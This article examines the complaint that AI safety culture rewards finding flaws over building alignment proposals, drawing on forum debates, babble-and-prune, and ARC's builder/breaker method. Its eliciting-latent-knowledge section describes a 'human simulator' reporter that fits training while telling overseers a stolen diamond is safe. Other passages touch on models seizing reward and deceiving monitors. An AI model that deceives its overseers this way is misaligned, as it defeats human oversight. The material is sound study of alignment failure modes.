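# Claims that AI safety culture rewards flaw-finding over building

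## What the complaint says and what would count as evidence

AI safety studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Alignment research, a part of the field, asks how to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Some people in the field complain that finding flaws in ideas for aligning AI earns more esteem than building and testing them. This complaint combines several claims that need different evidence, and people who repeat it often switch between them.

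### Proposals, prototypes and the forums

An alignment proposal describes a method for making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. In debate, a well-known example, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who knows less than they do, in the hope that the truth will be easier to defend than a falsehood. A proposal is a written argument until someone builds a prototype, a working version that people can test, usually on a small or current model. A prototype of debate could have two current language models argue over questions about a story while a judge who has not read it picks the winner.

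Much early alignment research appeared on three websites, "the forums" for short. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a discussion site about reasoning. The Alignment Forum is a later offshoot for alignment researchers, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. The Effective Altruism Forum is for the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good. On all three, readers vote posts and comments up or down, and comments appear below the post, so readers often see a proposal and its refutation on the same page, each with a score.

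There were practical reasons for working this way. The systems that worried people did not exist yet, so claims about how a far more capable AI would behave could not be tested. The subject also did not fit easily into academia until recently, writes Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of the research training programme MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). He adds that the movements that popularised AI safety came largely from academics and individual technology workers, and that their culture prized rigour and the lone technical genius.

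Some researchers also simply preferred theory, which annoyed others. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner objected that Paul Christiano, who had once led OpenAI's alignment team, was now trying to solve alignment with elaborate mathematics. Aschenbrenner wrote that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiment, often through crude hacks and intuition, and he expected progress in alignment to come the same way.

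### Three versions of the complaint

Adam Shimi defended flawed ideas in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, which he wrote in 2022 at Conjecture, then a new alignment startup. He began by admitting that he would not bet on any existing alignment proposal. He still thought the field was progressing, because research seldom advances by one clearly correct insight. For example, Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's, and computer science grew out of a dry dispute over the foundations of mathematics. Shimi took his title from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who recalled that his friend Yutaka Taniyama made "many mistakes, mostly in the right direction"; their later conjecture gave Andrew Wiles his route to Fermat's last theorem. Shimi also borrowed the startup investor Paul Graham's habit of asking what a lame idea could grow into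 before asking what is wrong with it.

He then applied the habit to seven lines of alignment research, stating his doubts about each and then what it was useful for. One was eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when its overseers cannot check the answer. Shimi disagreed with the Alignment Research Center's constraints on the problem, its way of stating the problem and every proposed solution. He still valued ELK because it had pushed people either to solve the problem or to explain why nobody could. He doubted that Alex Turner's theorems on power-seeking matched the way goals arise in real systems, but credited them with revealing subtleties that informal argument had hidden. Shimi was not asking anyone to stop criticising, and he expected to continue doing it himself. He also noted that all these researchers already understood the standard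 reasons for thinking alignment is hard.

Commenters found a real gap in the argument. One agreed that many great ideas first looked like garbage, but bet that many bad ideas had too, and asked whether the hidden successes shared any features that people could have recognised at the time. The same commenter pointed out that even if poor ideas have often ended up solving *some* important problem, that is little reassurance when a field has to solve one particular problem. Another warned against assuming that alignment has a solution, and wanted at least a few people to try to prove that it has none, as Gödel did for the hope that mathematics could be both complete and consistent. Shimi later told him that he was open to such work. I think the first objection is the most damaging to the historical part of the case, because Shimi's examples are all successes and he doesn't count the flawed ideas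 that led nowhere.

He also said nothing about who earns esteem. In his essay, he explains why it would be a loss if flawed proposals were abandoned early, but he doesn't settle whether they are.

Kidd came closer to that question in a comment under *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth's gloomy 2024 postmortem of the field. Wentworth had imagined two researchers. Alice spends months on ELK, realises that she has no traction and moves to governance work. Bob spends months on debate, gets some small but tangible results and feels that he is making progress. Wentworth sympathised with Alice. Kidd thought Wentworth was wildly overconfident about both research directions. He wrote that theory can sometimes rule out a whole class of solutions, but that nobody had done that for ELK or debate. People had only raised worst-case objections, which can be correct and still leave plenty of room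 for solutions in other cases. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is intractable in general (as far as anyone knows), but fast methods exist for restricted versions of it.

Kidd suspected that iterative work often looks hopeless because people stop at the first apparent hurdle. If Akbir Khan and his colleagues had treated debate as unsolvable, they would never have published their experiments on debating language models. Kidd wanted newcomers to learn the standard criticisms and then run the experiments anyway. In the builder/breaker method, one side proposes a solution and the other looks for a counterexample. The skill he found most lacking in alignment was turning these moves into experiments on the most advanced language models. He wanted more people to learn the method, and he praised Wentworth for teaching it at MATS. Abram Demski writes in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*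 (2022) that a counterexample is supposed to inform the next proposal, so a field that stops at the counterexample is using only half the method.

Neither man complained about status, but the pseudonymous LessWrong writer lc did, in *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* (2023). The title combines hacker slang, roughly "show a proof of concept or get out", with a rude word for people who are better with words than with things. lc starts from the premise that, when predictions are equally vague, the public gives more credit to a thinker who forecasts upheaval than to one who forecasts stability, because people remember changes more easily than the many occasions when nothing changed. As a remedy, lc proposed granting status only after someone has demonstrated a failure, ideally in a deployed product and at least in a toy program.

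Kidd's own complaint about status, *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), concerned a different group. He argued that researchers and prolific writers have higher status than people who start organisations. A researcher who only builds prototypes would rank above founders, so the essay lends little support to the idea that critics outrank people who build alignment methods. Kidd also warned that the essay contained many hot takes with less backing than he would like, and that as a founder he had a conflict of interest.

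### Esteem, conduct and harm

The complaint contains three claims. The esteem claim is that people gain more standing by criticizing proposals than by making them. The conduct claim is that few proposals are built or tested because criticism stops them first. The harm claim is that the field makes less progress because of its preference for finding flaws.

Suppose that twenty people post proposals in one year and a single commenter finds a flaw in each.

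- The commenter collects the most votes and the best job offer, while the twenty authors shrug, build their prototypes on schedule and learn what they would have learned anyway. Only the esteem claim is true.
- Nobody thanks the commenter, but eighteen authors read the objections and give up before building anything. All eighteen ideas were hopeless, and the time saved goes to the two good ones. Only the conduct claim is true.
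- The commenter gains no special standing and all twenty authors build their prototypes, but each first spends six months answering objections that a week of experiments would have settled. Only the harm claim is true.

Votes, citations, jobs and grants all bear on the esteem claim. Votes are the easiest to collect, but they are also the most easily misread. LessWrong's index of posts on *security mindset*, the habit of looking for ways a system could fail, lists a 2022 post by a security professional who urges alignment researchers to hunt for failures, with 369 points, and lc's demand that people demonstrate them, with 162. The gap is weak evidence that fault-finding earns more esteem, because the posts differ in age, subject and quality, and neither attacks or offers a particular proposal. A fair count would compare criticisms with the proposals they answer, and would allow for how famous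 each writer already was.

A test of the complaint would also have to count posts rather than people, since the same people find flaws and build. Shimi's list included Wentworth in 2022 as the author of a promising but doubtful idea, and in 2024 Wentworth dismissed most of the field.

Jobs and grants are stronger evidence because they cost somebody money, though people can still read the same figures in opposite ways. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. In the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd offered the fall as a sign of rising standards. A critic replied that one would expect the same fall if more people were learning to game the selection, and thought the participants had become worse at explaining why AI might be dangerous at all. To test the esteem claim, one would need to know how many successful applicants had made their names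 by finding flaws in proposals and how many by building something.

The basic figure for the conduct claim is the share of proposals that reached a prototype. To find it, someone would have to list the proposals from a given period, including the obscure ones, and trace what became of each. A low share would not prove the claim, which is about why proposals don't reach a prototype. Authors also drop ideas because they lack money or computing power, or because no existing model is capable enough to test them. Kidd's comment suggests another cause, since if alignment researchers lack the skill of turning arguments into experiments, few proposals would reach a prototype even on a forum where every reply was kind. The useful cases are those where an author had the means to test an idea and dropped it after reading an objection.

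The harm claim is the hardest to check, because it needs a comparison with a field or a period in which criticism had less weight. Machine learning is the obvious candidate, and Aschenbrenner makes this comparison informally when he contrasts hacks that worked with theory that had yet to deliver. But machine learning researchers usually find out quickly whether a method works, while alignment researchers who worry about systems that do not exist yet may not. Comparing alignment research before and after it turned towards experiment avoids that problem, but the models, the funding and the number of researchers all changed over the same years. The two sides also disagree about what progress is. Kidd counts Bob's debate results as progress, while for Wentworth they may only show that Bob chose an easier problem.

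### Three rebuttals

Some people answer that the complaint is outdated because the field has already moved to experiments. *What just happened?*, a critical account of that move, says it began around the time OpenAI was founded, and Kidd reports a growing shift at MATS from theoretical to empirical mentors.

Others consider the habit of criticism justified. They reason, as elspood does in *Security Mindset* (2022), that a system will fail in any way nobody designed it to withstand, so the search for failures has to start early.

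Wentworth's postmortem supports the opposite view, that researchers get too much credit for building what is easy to build rather than what is likely to help.

These answers address different parts of the complaint. The charge that the complaint is outdated bears mainly on the conduct claim as a description of the present, the security argument on the harm claim, and the streetlight argument on the esteem claim. The answers are also in some tension with each other. Anyone who thinks both that criticism deserved the place it once had and that the field has since moved on to building has to conclude that the field got worse, which is roughly what Wentworth thinks happened.

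## Models of generating and criticising ideas

The claim that this culture does harm depends on how criticism affects the supply of good ideas. Forum writers have offered two simple models of this, babble and prune and builder/breaker. Babble and prune began as a description of one person's thinking. Builder/breaker is a working method of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded. The models help in working out when a field would have too much or too little criticism, though their inventors were not trying to settle the complaint.

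### Babble and prune

*Babble* (2018), by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer alkjash, is about how people produce knowledge. Alkjash found their own thinking closer to generating random candidates and then filtering them than to the orderly, deliberate process people tend to describe as rational thought. Alkjash gives the example of choosing the next word in a sentence.

The babble step generates candidates with a weak, local filter. If a writer needs a verb for what a bridge did under a heavy lorry, the filter checks only that a word is the right part of speech and roughly fits the subject, so "sagged", "groaned", "collapsed" and "danced" all pass. The prune step applies a strong, global filter, which judges each word by its effect on the whole sentence. It checks that the writer believes the result, that the connotations are right and that the thought reads smoothly, so it rejects "collapsed"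 if the bridge is still standing.

People can improve the two steps separately, and a stricter filter gives better output. But alkjash noticed a common fault. When someone's filter is much better than their generator, everything they think of saying sounds embarrassing or empty, so they say nothing. This mostly happens to people who read and listen far more than they write or speak. What they read has passed somebody else's filter, and it raises their standards faster than their ability to meet them. The remedy is to relax the filter for a while, even if that produces some platitudes, until the generator catches up. People with the opposite fault, who say whatever comes to mind, need to read more and improve their filter. LessWrong's wiki entry on babble and prune likewise warns against both judging ideas too early and never judging them.

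Commenters suggested why an over-strict filter might do lasting damage. One compared the problem to training a generative adversarial network, in which a generator network produces images and a discriminator network is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. If the discriminator catches every fake, the generator gets no information about which fakes came closer, and it stops improving. Another commenter thought that people learn to generate ideas from the ones their filter has accepted, so a filter that accepts almost nothing leaves them with almost nothing to learn from. This commenter had relaxed their own filter in conversation over the past year and now felt able to restore it.

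These models rest on introspection and analogy, though psychologists have run brainstorming experiments on related questions. In the comparison with image-making, the generator has nothing to learn from because every picture gets the same verdict, a condition that the complaint about safety culture usually leaves out. A critic who explains that one proposal fails at the outset and another only in a remote case has rejected both, but the people who proposed them can learn from the difference. A field could therefore reject nearly everything and still improve its proposals, provided that the rejections were informative.

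One reader of *Babble* asked whether LessWrong was particularly unfriendly to babble, especially the kind that several people produce together, and another shared the worry. Both were giving impressions of a general discussion site, and neither mentioned alignment proposals, so their remarks are weak support for the claim about conduct.

### When the space of ideas is very large

Relaxing the filter helps only if the generator produces ideas worth keeping. A commenter on *Babble* objected that there are far too many possible thoughts for random generation ever to reach one that a sensible filter would accept. Arithmetic supports the objection. A plan that involves 100 independent yes-or-no choices has 2^100 versions, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Checking a billion of them per second would take about forty trillion years. If only a handful of versions work, encouraging people to post more random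 ones is useless.

The commenter answered that babble comes from pattern matching trained by experience, so it isn't random. Another participant made a similar point with AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, in which one network suggests promising moves and a search procedure evaluates them. The network has already learned a great deal, so the search can ignore nearly all legal moves. The psychologist Donald Campbell had reached much the same view by 1960. He held that all real gains in knowledge come from blind variation and selective retention, and that the shortcuts people use to avoid blind search came from earlier searches.

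John Wentworth, who later wrote the gloomy postmortem of the field, thought *Babble* was basically right about how people think. But he called the procedure it describes "a pretty lame algorithm" and began writing about how to do better, for instance by paying attention to a problem's constraints.

If Wentworth is right, criticism can help researchers generate ideas. When an objection correctly identifies a constraint, they can skip the proposals that violate it, which may be most of them in a large space. But if the objection is wrong, or holds only in unusual cases, they skip those proposals for no good reason. How a field turns objections into constraints therefore matters a good deal, and ARC has described its own method in detail.

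### A round of builder/breaker

In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu presented their work as a game between a builder and a breaker, set in an imaginary building called the SmartVault. An AI system operates the building's many machines to protect a diamond from thieves. Part of the system, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted video, and the system picks actions that lead to videos they like. But a sequence that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake may produce just as good a video as one that protects it. The predictor must in some sense represent the swap to predict the footage correctly, even though the people watching see only a diamond.

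The builder first proposes a simple strategy, which is to add a "reporter" to the predictor. The reporter is an extra part that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The builder would train it on situations simple enough that people can be sure of the answer, and hope it also answers honestly in situations they can't follow.

The breaker replies with a test case in which the predictor and people represent the world with different Bayes nets (networks of variables linked by probabilities). The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person has a single variable for where the diamond is.

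The builder then says that a good reporter in this case would translate the predictor's variables into the human ones, looking up what is at each point and working out from that where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues called this reporter the direct translator.

The breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce, the human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video. People always judge the training examples correctly, so the simulator and the translator give identical answers, and the training data doesn't favour the honest translator. If the labellers make even one mistake, training will favour the simulator, because it copies the mistake. When there is a sophisticated theft, the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

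The builder's last option is to argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible, for example because a real neural network will reason in a messier way than a Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues accepted this but did not think it saved the strategy. The scenario is neither contradictory nor physically impossible, and they saw no reason why a messy predictor would make honesty easier to train. The breaker wins the round because nothing in the strategy prevents training from producing the simulator, even though the breaker hasn't shown that it would.

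The flaw in the last proposal is that the labels record what an observer would believe. In the next proposal, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the answer wrong in training, so training no longer favours it.

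But the breaker can imagine a reporter that checks all hundred weaknesses, as an exceptionally thorough human would. This reporter does well in training but fails when the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows. The builder then proposes that AI assistants teach people the missing science. The breaker replies that this might take far more computing power than training the original system did. Each proposal answers the previous objection but leaves a narrower one.

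### How strict the method is in practice

As a filter, this is about as strict as a filter can be. ARC rules out a strategy after finding a single plausible case in which it fails, however improbable the case. Christiano and colleagues feared that a strategy which worked for human-level AI might break down soon afterwards, too late for anyone to find another. They also thought that the worst case could be the quicker one to work on, because the players can reason about very simple examples instead of waiting for experiments. In their view, a strategy was ready for testing once it appeared to work on paper, so a shortage of prototypes in this line of work would say little about the forums. (ARC did soon bring outsiders in, with a prize for new ELK proposals.)

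Christiano's own practice was looser than the rule. In *My research methodology* (2021), a forerunner of the ELK report, he estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that survived all plausible failure stories. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and only empirical work would matter, so he wanted theoretical and empirical research to go on in parallel.

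Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked Christiano in the comments how he could tell when a failure story was compelling enough to send him back to looking for a new algorithm. Shah was thinking of iterated amplification, a scheme in which AI assistants help people evaluate AI systems. Christiano had worked on it for years, although critics had raised the essential objection early on. Christiano answered that he had "a pretty low bar" and treated a story as plausible until someone showed otherwise. But he also said that he had probably never had a version of the scheme that he couldn't imagine failing, and that until mid-2017 he still thought something like it might work without many big changes. His standard for calling something a solution was strict, but it evidently did not stop him from working on ideas that failed it.

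Christiano also filtered the breaker's stories. In one, an AI predicts the world by simulating it at the level of atoms. This story was inconsistent, because no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. Christiano then repaired the story by making the simulation less detailed, and the objection still held. Readers who treat the first plausible objection as final skip this kind of check.

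Despite this detail, the method offers little help with coming up with ideas. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* makes this criticism of both write-ups, which lack detail about any steps besides proposing solutions and generating counterexamples.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a programme that involves a good deal of building. ARC now wants to estimate from a network's internal workings how often it would behave catastrophically, without waiting to see an example. It already has an algorithm that estimates the average output of one simple type of network more efficiently than running the network on random inputs. The algorithm's guarantee applies to the average network of that type, which is weaker than a guarantee for the worst case.

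Worst-case objections still shape ARC's work. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn anything from its code beyond what it does with each input. ARC's analysis would fail on a network scrambled this way. In response to this counterexample, ARC plans to watch the network during training and record its structure as it forms.

### Demski's cooperative game and Turner's reply

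Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* describes the builder and the breaker as both mapping the space of proposals, and rejects the idea that one wins at the other's expense. The breaker is mainly responsible for avoiding false acceptance (keeping an idea that will not work), and the builder for avoiding false rejection (discarding an idea that would have worked).

The breaker, who looks for counterexamples to a proposal, has a duty to be helpful. Demski wants each counterexample to target a proposal's central flaw and to rule out as many similar proposals as possible. The human simulator, a system that models the feedback process in detail, is a good example. It threatens any plan that relies on human feedback alone, because it will fit the feedback as well as the system the designers wanted. When a breaker can raise only a minor technical objection, Demski takes it as a good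 sign, since a deeper flaw should have drawn a deeper objection. An author who gets many small complaints may therefore have a better plan than one who gets one fundamental objection, although the comments might look more hostile.

Demski also thinks that outsiders mistake counterexamples for forecasts. Someone who reads a lot of alignment research could easily conclude that researchers expect AI systems trained by reward to seize control of the reward signal, when the actual claim is that reward alone cannot rule this out. He allows for a version of the game that accounts for probability, which he illustrated in the comments with coins. If a plan needs at least one coin to land heads, the breaker can object that they might all land tails. With ten coins, that happens about once in a thousand tries, which may be too often when the stakes are high. With billions of coins, the builder can ignore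 the objection.

Alex Turner, whose power-seeking theorems Shimi had listed as useful but flawed, disagreed. Commenting as TurnTrout, he wrote that the game encourages researchers to assume one speculative danger after another until they are "exploring a tiny and contorted part of solution-space" and may have lost touch with the real problem.

Turner gave the example of a network that has learned from ordinary data and by imitation, and is then rewarded for approaching diamonds. He conjectured that such a network would not at first model its own training in any detail. The early rewards would then strengthen its concept of a diamond, and a motive to pursue reward for its own sake might never develop. He accepted that this could be wrong. He complained that people who play builder/breaker tend to conclude that basic reinforcement learning won't work, when they could ask which training conditions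 would produce the feared outcome. Researchers could investigate that question with existing networks.

Demski replied that a builder is free to make this argument, and that if the breaker uncovers a testable assumption, the next move can be to test it. He wondered whether Turner had found a flaw in the game or only in the way people play it. Turner largely accepted the distinction and said he was criticising his own experience of the process, which he remembered imperfectly. His comment is therefore one researcher's account of how the game was played, and it leaves the method itself mostly intact. But Demski also admitted a bias against experiments of this kind, because he doesn't see how to generalise confidently from present systems to far more capable ones. A player with that bias will seldom run the tests that are supposed to keep the game in touch with reality.

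Their exchange also raised a problem with very broad counterexamples. Demski had argued that some part of a large enough network will already be modelling the training process, so training has to work actively against that part. Turner answered that this argument would apply to any training objective, even a perfect one. Another commenter thought this might be the cleanest explanation of why alignment is hard, but Turner thought the argument was bogus. An objection that rules out every proposal is either an important discovery or a mistake, and a mistaken objection does more harm the more proposals it rules out.

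### What a strict screen costs

A small calculation with made-up numbers shows how the two kinds of error trade off. Suppose researchers propose 100 ideas, of which 5 are good, and critics screen them before anyone runs a test. Suppose also that a test always reveals whether an idea is good.

A lenient screen passes 90% of the good ideas and 40% of the bad ones. That sends 4.5 good and 38 bad ideas on to testing, or 42.5 in all. A strict screen passes 40% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones, which makes 2 good and 4.75 bad, or 6.75 in all. (The fractions are averages over many batches.)

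Let V be the value of finding a good idea and c the cost of a test. The lenient screen yields 4.5V − 42.5c and the strict one 2V − 6.75c. The lenient screen wastes far more tests, but it comes out ahead when 2.5V is greater than 35.75c, that is, when a good idea is worth more than 14.3 times the cost of a test. Comparing both screens with no screen gives the following.

| Policy | Ideas tested | Good ideas found | Best policy when V is |
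|---|---|---|---|
| Strict screen | 6.75 | 2 | between about 3.4c and 14.3c |
| Lenient screen | 42.5 | 4.5 | between 14.3c and 115c |
| No screen | 100 | 5 | above 115c |

If V is below about 3.4c, none of these policies pays for itself.

The less time a test takes, the more lenient the screening should be. Suppose a good idea is worth 60 weeks of a researcher's time. If a test takes six weeks, V is 10c and the strict screen is best. If better tools cut the test to two weeks, V is 30c and the lenient screen is best. At half a week per test, V is 120c, and the researchers should test everything without screening. A level of criticism that made sense when tests were slow or impossible can therefore become excessive when tests get faster, even if the ideas are no better and the critics judge them just as well.

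The threshold is also sensitive to other assumptions. If only one idea in 100 is good, leniency is worthwhile only if V exceeds about 70c. This supports the commenter who reminded Shimi that many bad ideas had also looked like garbage. But the calculation treats a failed test as pure loss, and Shimi's point was that failures can be productive. If what the field learns from each failed test is worth half the test's cost, the threshold for the original batch falls from 14.3c to about 7.7c.

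The case for the lenient screen also depends on whether the field needs many good ideas or just one. If its mistakes are independent, the strict screen passes at least one of the five good ideas about 92% of the time. If one is enough and the rest add nothing, the lenient screen's extra tests add very little, and V has to exceed roughly 460c to justify them. But if the five good ideas belong to the same family, and a single broad counterexample determines whether all of them pass or none do, the strict screen's chance of passing any good idea drops to 40% and the threshold falls to about 72c. Broad counterexamples save the most work when they are right, as Demski wants, but they can also wrongly reject several good ideas at once.

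All of this leaves out the harm done when a bad idea passes its test and fails later, perhaps irreversibly. Counting that harm would favour the strict screen.

### Where the real filter sits

None of these models shows whether the filter in AI safety is too strict. That depends on what share of good proposals critics reject, which is hard to measure because untested good proposals look the same as bad ones. The direct way to find out would be to fund capable people to build a random sample of dismissed proposals and see how many work. But this test would miss flaws that don't show up in current AI models, which are the ones Demski worries about.

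Proposals that researchers built despite objections, such as debate, provide some evidence of how many good ideas critics have rejected. But researchers chose which proposals to build, presumably the ones they thought were best, so the success rate of those proposals would overstate that number.

It is also unclear what to measure. The calculation has one screen that can stop a test, whereas a real proposal faces the author's own doubts, the comments under the post, a funder and perhaps an employer. Commenters have no veto, and an author with a salary and a computing budget can ignore them, as Christiano in effect did with the early objections to iterated amplification. An author without either may need a funder who has read the comments. The filter that alkjash described is even harder to observe because it stops ideas before they are posted, so they leave no record on any forum.

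## The costs and rewards of criticising and of proposing

Authors who expect a hostile reception may keep an idea to themselves. Whether they are right to do so depends on how much effort and risk they take on by proposing it, and how much others take on by criticising it. People who complain about the culture think critics have the advantage. They argue that an objection takes minutes while a prototype takes months, and that one counterexample can defeat a proposal that no number of successes would prove. They also argue that authors put their names to something that can fail, while critics risk little and are seldom found out when they stop a good idea.

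### Minutes against months

In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Oliver Habryka (2025) said his best guess was that answering a critical comment to most readers' satisfaction takes about five times as long as writing one. Habryka runs LessWrong, and he was explaining why he had banned one of its most prolific critics for three years. By that estimate, if ten readers each spend six minutes writing an objection, an hour in total, the author needs about five hours to reply.

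He also said that such threads tend to start with the critic asking what a word means or complaining that a definition is loose. The author writes a long answer, the critic calls it inadequate, and the author tries again. The critic never has to assert anything and can leave at any time without anyone minding, but an author who leaves seems to be dodging the question. Achmiz defended this arrangement, arguing that readers should presume an author ignorant if a simple request for clarification goes unanswered, and that people without time for commenters shouldn't post on a discussion forum. The moderators rejected that principle, but most authors never saw them do so.

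Habryka's account also suggests that vote counts may be an unreliable measure of esteem. He thought that readers rarely downvote a question or critique at the top of a thread, and that fewer people vote on each further level of replies. He believed that only the moderators and a handful of very active users were still voting about three levels down. He doesn't look at individual votes and admitted that he might be wrong. If he is right, a critic's high score deep in a thread may reflect the opinion of five or six people.

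The disputes Habryka recounts are about definitions, tone and the right to moderate, not prototypes. He also considered Achmiz's effect on the site unique enough that not much else had to change, which fits badly with a complaint about a whole culture. But when he asked people about LessWrong's culture, more than half the time they either praised it for forcing them to get their arguments together or said posting there was unrewarding because commenters tear apart some incidental point. Both impressions often came from Achmiz's comments.

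Criticism that takes little effort is also well worth it when it is correct. Suppose a prototype would take 500 hours to build, and one objection takes an hour of the critic's time and five of the author's. The objection saves time on average if it has more than a 1.2% chance of stopping a hopeless project, as long as it doesn't stop a good one.

### Careful criticism is scarce

Detailed criticism of research takes a lot of work, and alignment researchers have complained that they get too little of it. *Review AI Alignment posts*, an appeal to take part in LessWrong's yearly review of older posts, opens with the remark that many people in the field wished for more of a review process. It asked researchers to examine in depth some of the 88 alignment posts from 2021 that readers had nominated.

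Rohin Shah, whom the appeal named as having been consulted, was doubtful. He agreed that a lot of alignment work was conceptually confused or stated points without arguing for them. But he thought reviewers could fix that only if they reasoned better than the authors, and he didn't expect them to. He predicted that they would repeat the field's old disagreements about whether a line of work was worth doing at all, whereas he usually found discussion of the details useful. Another commenter objected that reviewers needn't make fewer mistakes than authors, as long as they make different ones. Shah accepted this but didn't change his prediction.

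A third participant suggested splitting reviews into two parts, one on whether the research is worth doing and one on whether its details hold up. This participant had the impression that academic reviewers do both, while forum commenters often assess whether research is worth doing but seldom check the details. Shah thought academic reviewers spent most of their effort on the details. He also doubted that typical forum commenters knew enough machine learning to judge the details of a machine learning paper.

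Shah had written reviews himself, several of them technical, in the about six months before the discussion. He also gave authors feedback on papers, but privately, because making it public would take perhaps ten times as much work. He would have to write for readers with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard. He guessed that his public reviews were of little value to anyone except the authors he reviewed.

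Shah's account fits poorly with the simple version of the esteem claim. If the field rewarded criticism as such, people like him would have a reason to do the extra work and publish. He seems to describe a field where a quick verdict on a research direction is much easier to get than a careful check of the argument. Some authors plainly wanted the careful check. In LessWrong's *Open Thread* (2023), a newcomer with a simple alignment method asked for pitfalls and earlier work, assumed that others must already have considered and discarded the idea, and knew of no alignment journal to send it to.

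The review's early voting gives some indication of what Alignment Forum members admired. The leading posts included the report on eliciting latent knowledge, a mathematical framework called finite factored sets, two accounts of how AI could go wrong, a debate between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky about how hard alignment is, and comments on Joe Carlsmith's report about power-seeking AI. Only the last is mainly a critique of someone else's work, and Carlsmith's report was an argument about risk, not an alignment proposal. Voters do seem to have liked descriptions of failure, but nothing in the list suggests that posts ranked highly because they criticised a particular proposal or built a prototype.

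### Counterexamples and successes

A single failure refutes a proposal that promises safety in every situation, while successful tests only limit how high the failure rate is likely to be. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the usual statistical rule puts its failure rate below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 300 such tests, the failure rate could still be about 1%. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses would pass all 300 about 97% of the time. These figures hold only if the tests resemble the situations the system will meet later, which many alignment researchers doubt.

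The asymmetry between criticising and proposing applies only to guarantees, which a single counterexample can refute. If an author claims that a monitoring method catches half of a model's attempts to deceive its users, one missed attempt does not refute the claim. A counterexample also needs its own support, a point Turner made in criticising builder/breaker.

Logic doesn't explain why critics would get more credit than people who propose solutions. A mathematical conjecture, like an alignment proposal, can be refuted by one counterexample but not proved by any list of confirmed cases, yet mathematicians give their highest honours mostly to people who prove theorems and build theories. If alignment researchers honour critics more, the reason must be how they have organised their field.

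In many arguments, criticising a claim takes more work than making it. The programmer Alberto Brandolini joked in 2013 that refuting bullshit takes ten times the energy of producing it. An author can claim in one sentence that a training method will work on systems far more capable than people. A critic who wants to refute this has to explain which assumption fails and why, perhaps with an experiment, and may find that no experiment on existing models can settle the matter.

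Habryka's five-to-one ratio and Brandolini's ten-to-one ratio are both guesses, and both can be right because the burden falls on whichever side has to be specific. A critic can leave the work to the author by asking "how would you define that?", and an author can leave it to the critic by offering a vague scheme with impressive terminology. On this view, how much criticism a forum gets matters less than how much of it commits the critic to a specific claim. Asking critics to name the step that fails would add no work for a careful reviewer but would slow down a lazy one considerably.

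### Who is exposed

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that criticism "needs to pay rent". In her view, the only really safe position in the movement is the gadfly's. People who try to do something open themselves to public judgement, she argued, and answering it takes time and hurts. They feel they have to answer at once, and because answering is visible, it passes for important work. An author who ignores a critic looks bad, but nobody keeps track of the grants she didn't apply for or the partnerships she didn't form because a critic made her feel like a fool. Elmore wanted people to judge criticism by its expected results, as effective altruists judge charities, and to find the courage to disregard some of it.

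A related post on the same forum, about the forum's nitpicking, reproduced an essay by the LessWrong writer Duncan Sabien, who sided with the Athenians against Socrates. In his account, Socrates gained status without contributing anything, by demanding definitions from others and never defending a position of his own. He thought a city benefits from one or two such people, but if the young start to imitate them, builders tire of it and leave, the proportion of critics rises, and the next builders have even less reason to stay. Sabien drew on a comment by Vaniver, another LessWrong member, who had once asked lapsed authors what would bring them back. They told him that harsh comments were a large part of what kept them away. The commenter they complained about most wrote no posts himself.

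Both posts describe a wider community than alignment researchers. Elmore had in mind people running projects of every kind, and Sabien's half-baked ideas could be about anything. Their evidence is also thin. The anonymous member who reposted Sabien's essay had largely stopped writing for the reasons it gives, and guessed that for every well-known member who left, tens to more than a hundred others had left silently, though nobody had counted them. Sabien wasn't a neutral observer, since he and Achmiz had quarrelled across many threads. Raymond Arnold's *moderation notes re recent said duncan threads* reports that LessWrong suspended both until they reached terms with the moderators, and describes both as among the users who drew the most complaints.

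Critics can be penalised too. Achmiz was rate-limited for three months, barred from commenting on one author's posts and finally banned. Some authors saw the ban as a loss. *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (2026) defends him at length, and its writer could think of nobody he would rather have at his side when he was afraid of fooling himself. Habryka himself granted that Achmiz had helped keep LessWrong from becoming like a professional network where everybody protects everybody else's reputation and readers learn nothing from the praise.

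One of Elmore's commenters thought she had misidentified the problem. He wrote that effective altruists had been too critical of ordinary people trying to do a good job and far too trusting of those with money and power. When he applied to the Future Fund, he had to answer questions about far-fetched harms his project might do, while FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that financed the fund, was running an enormous fraud.

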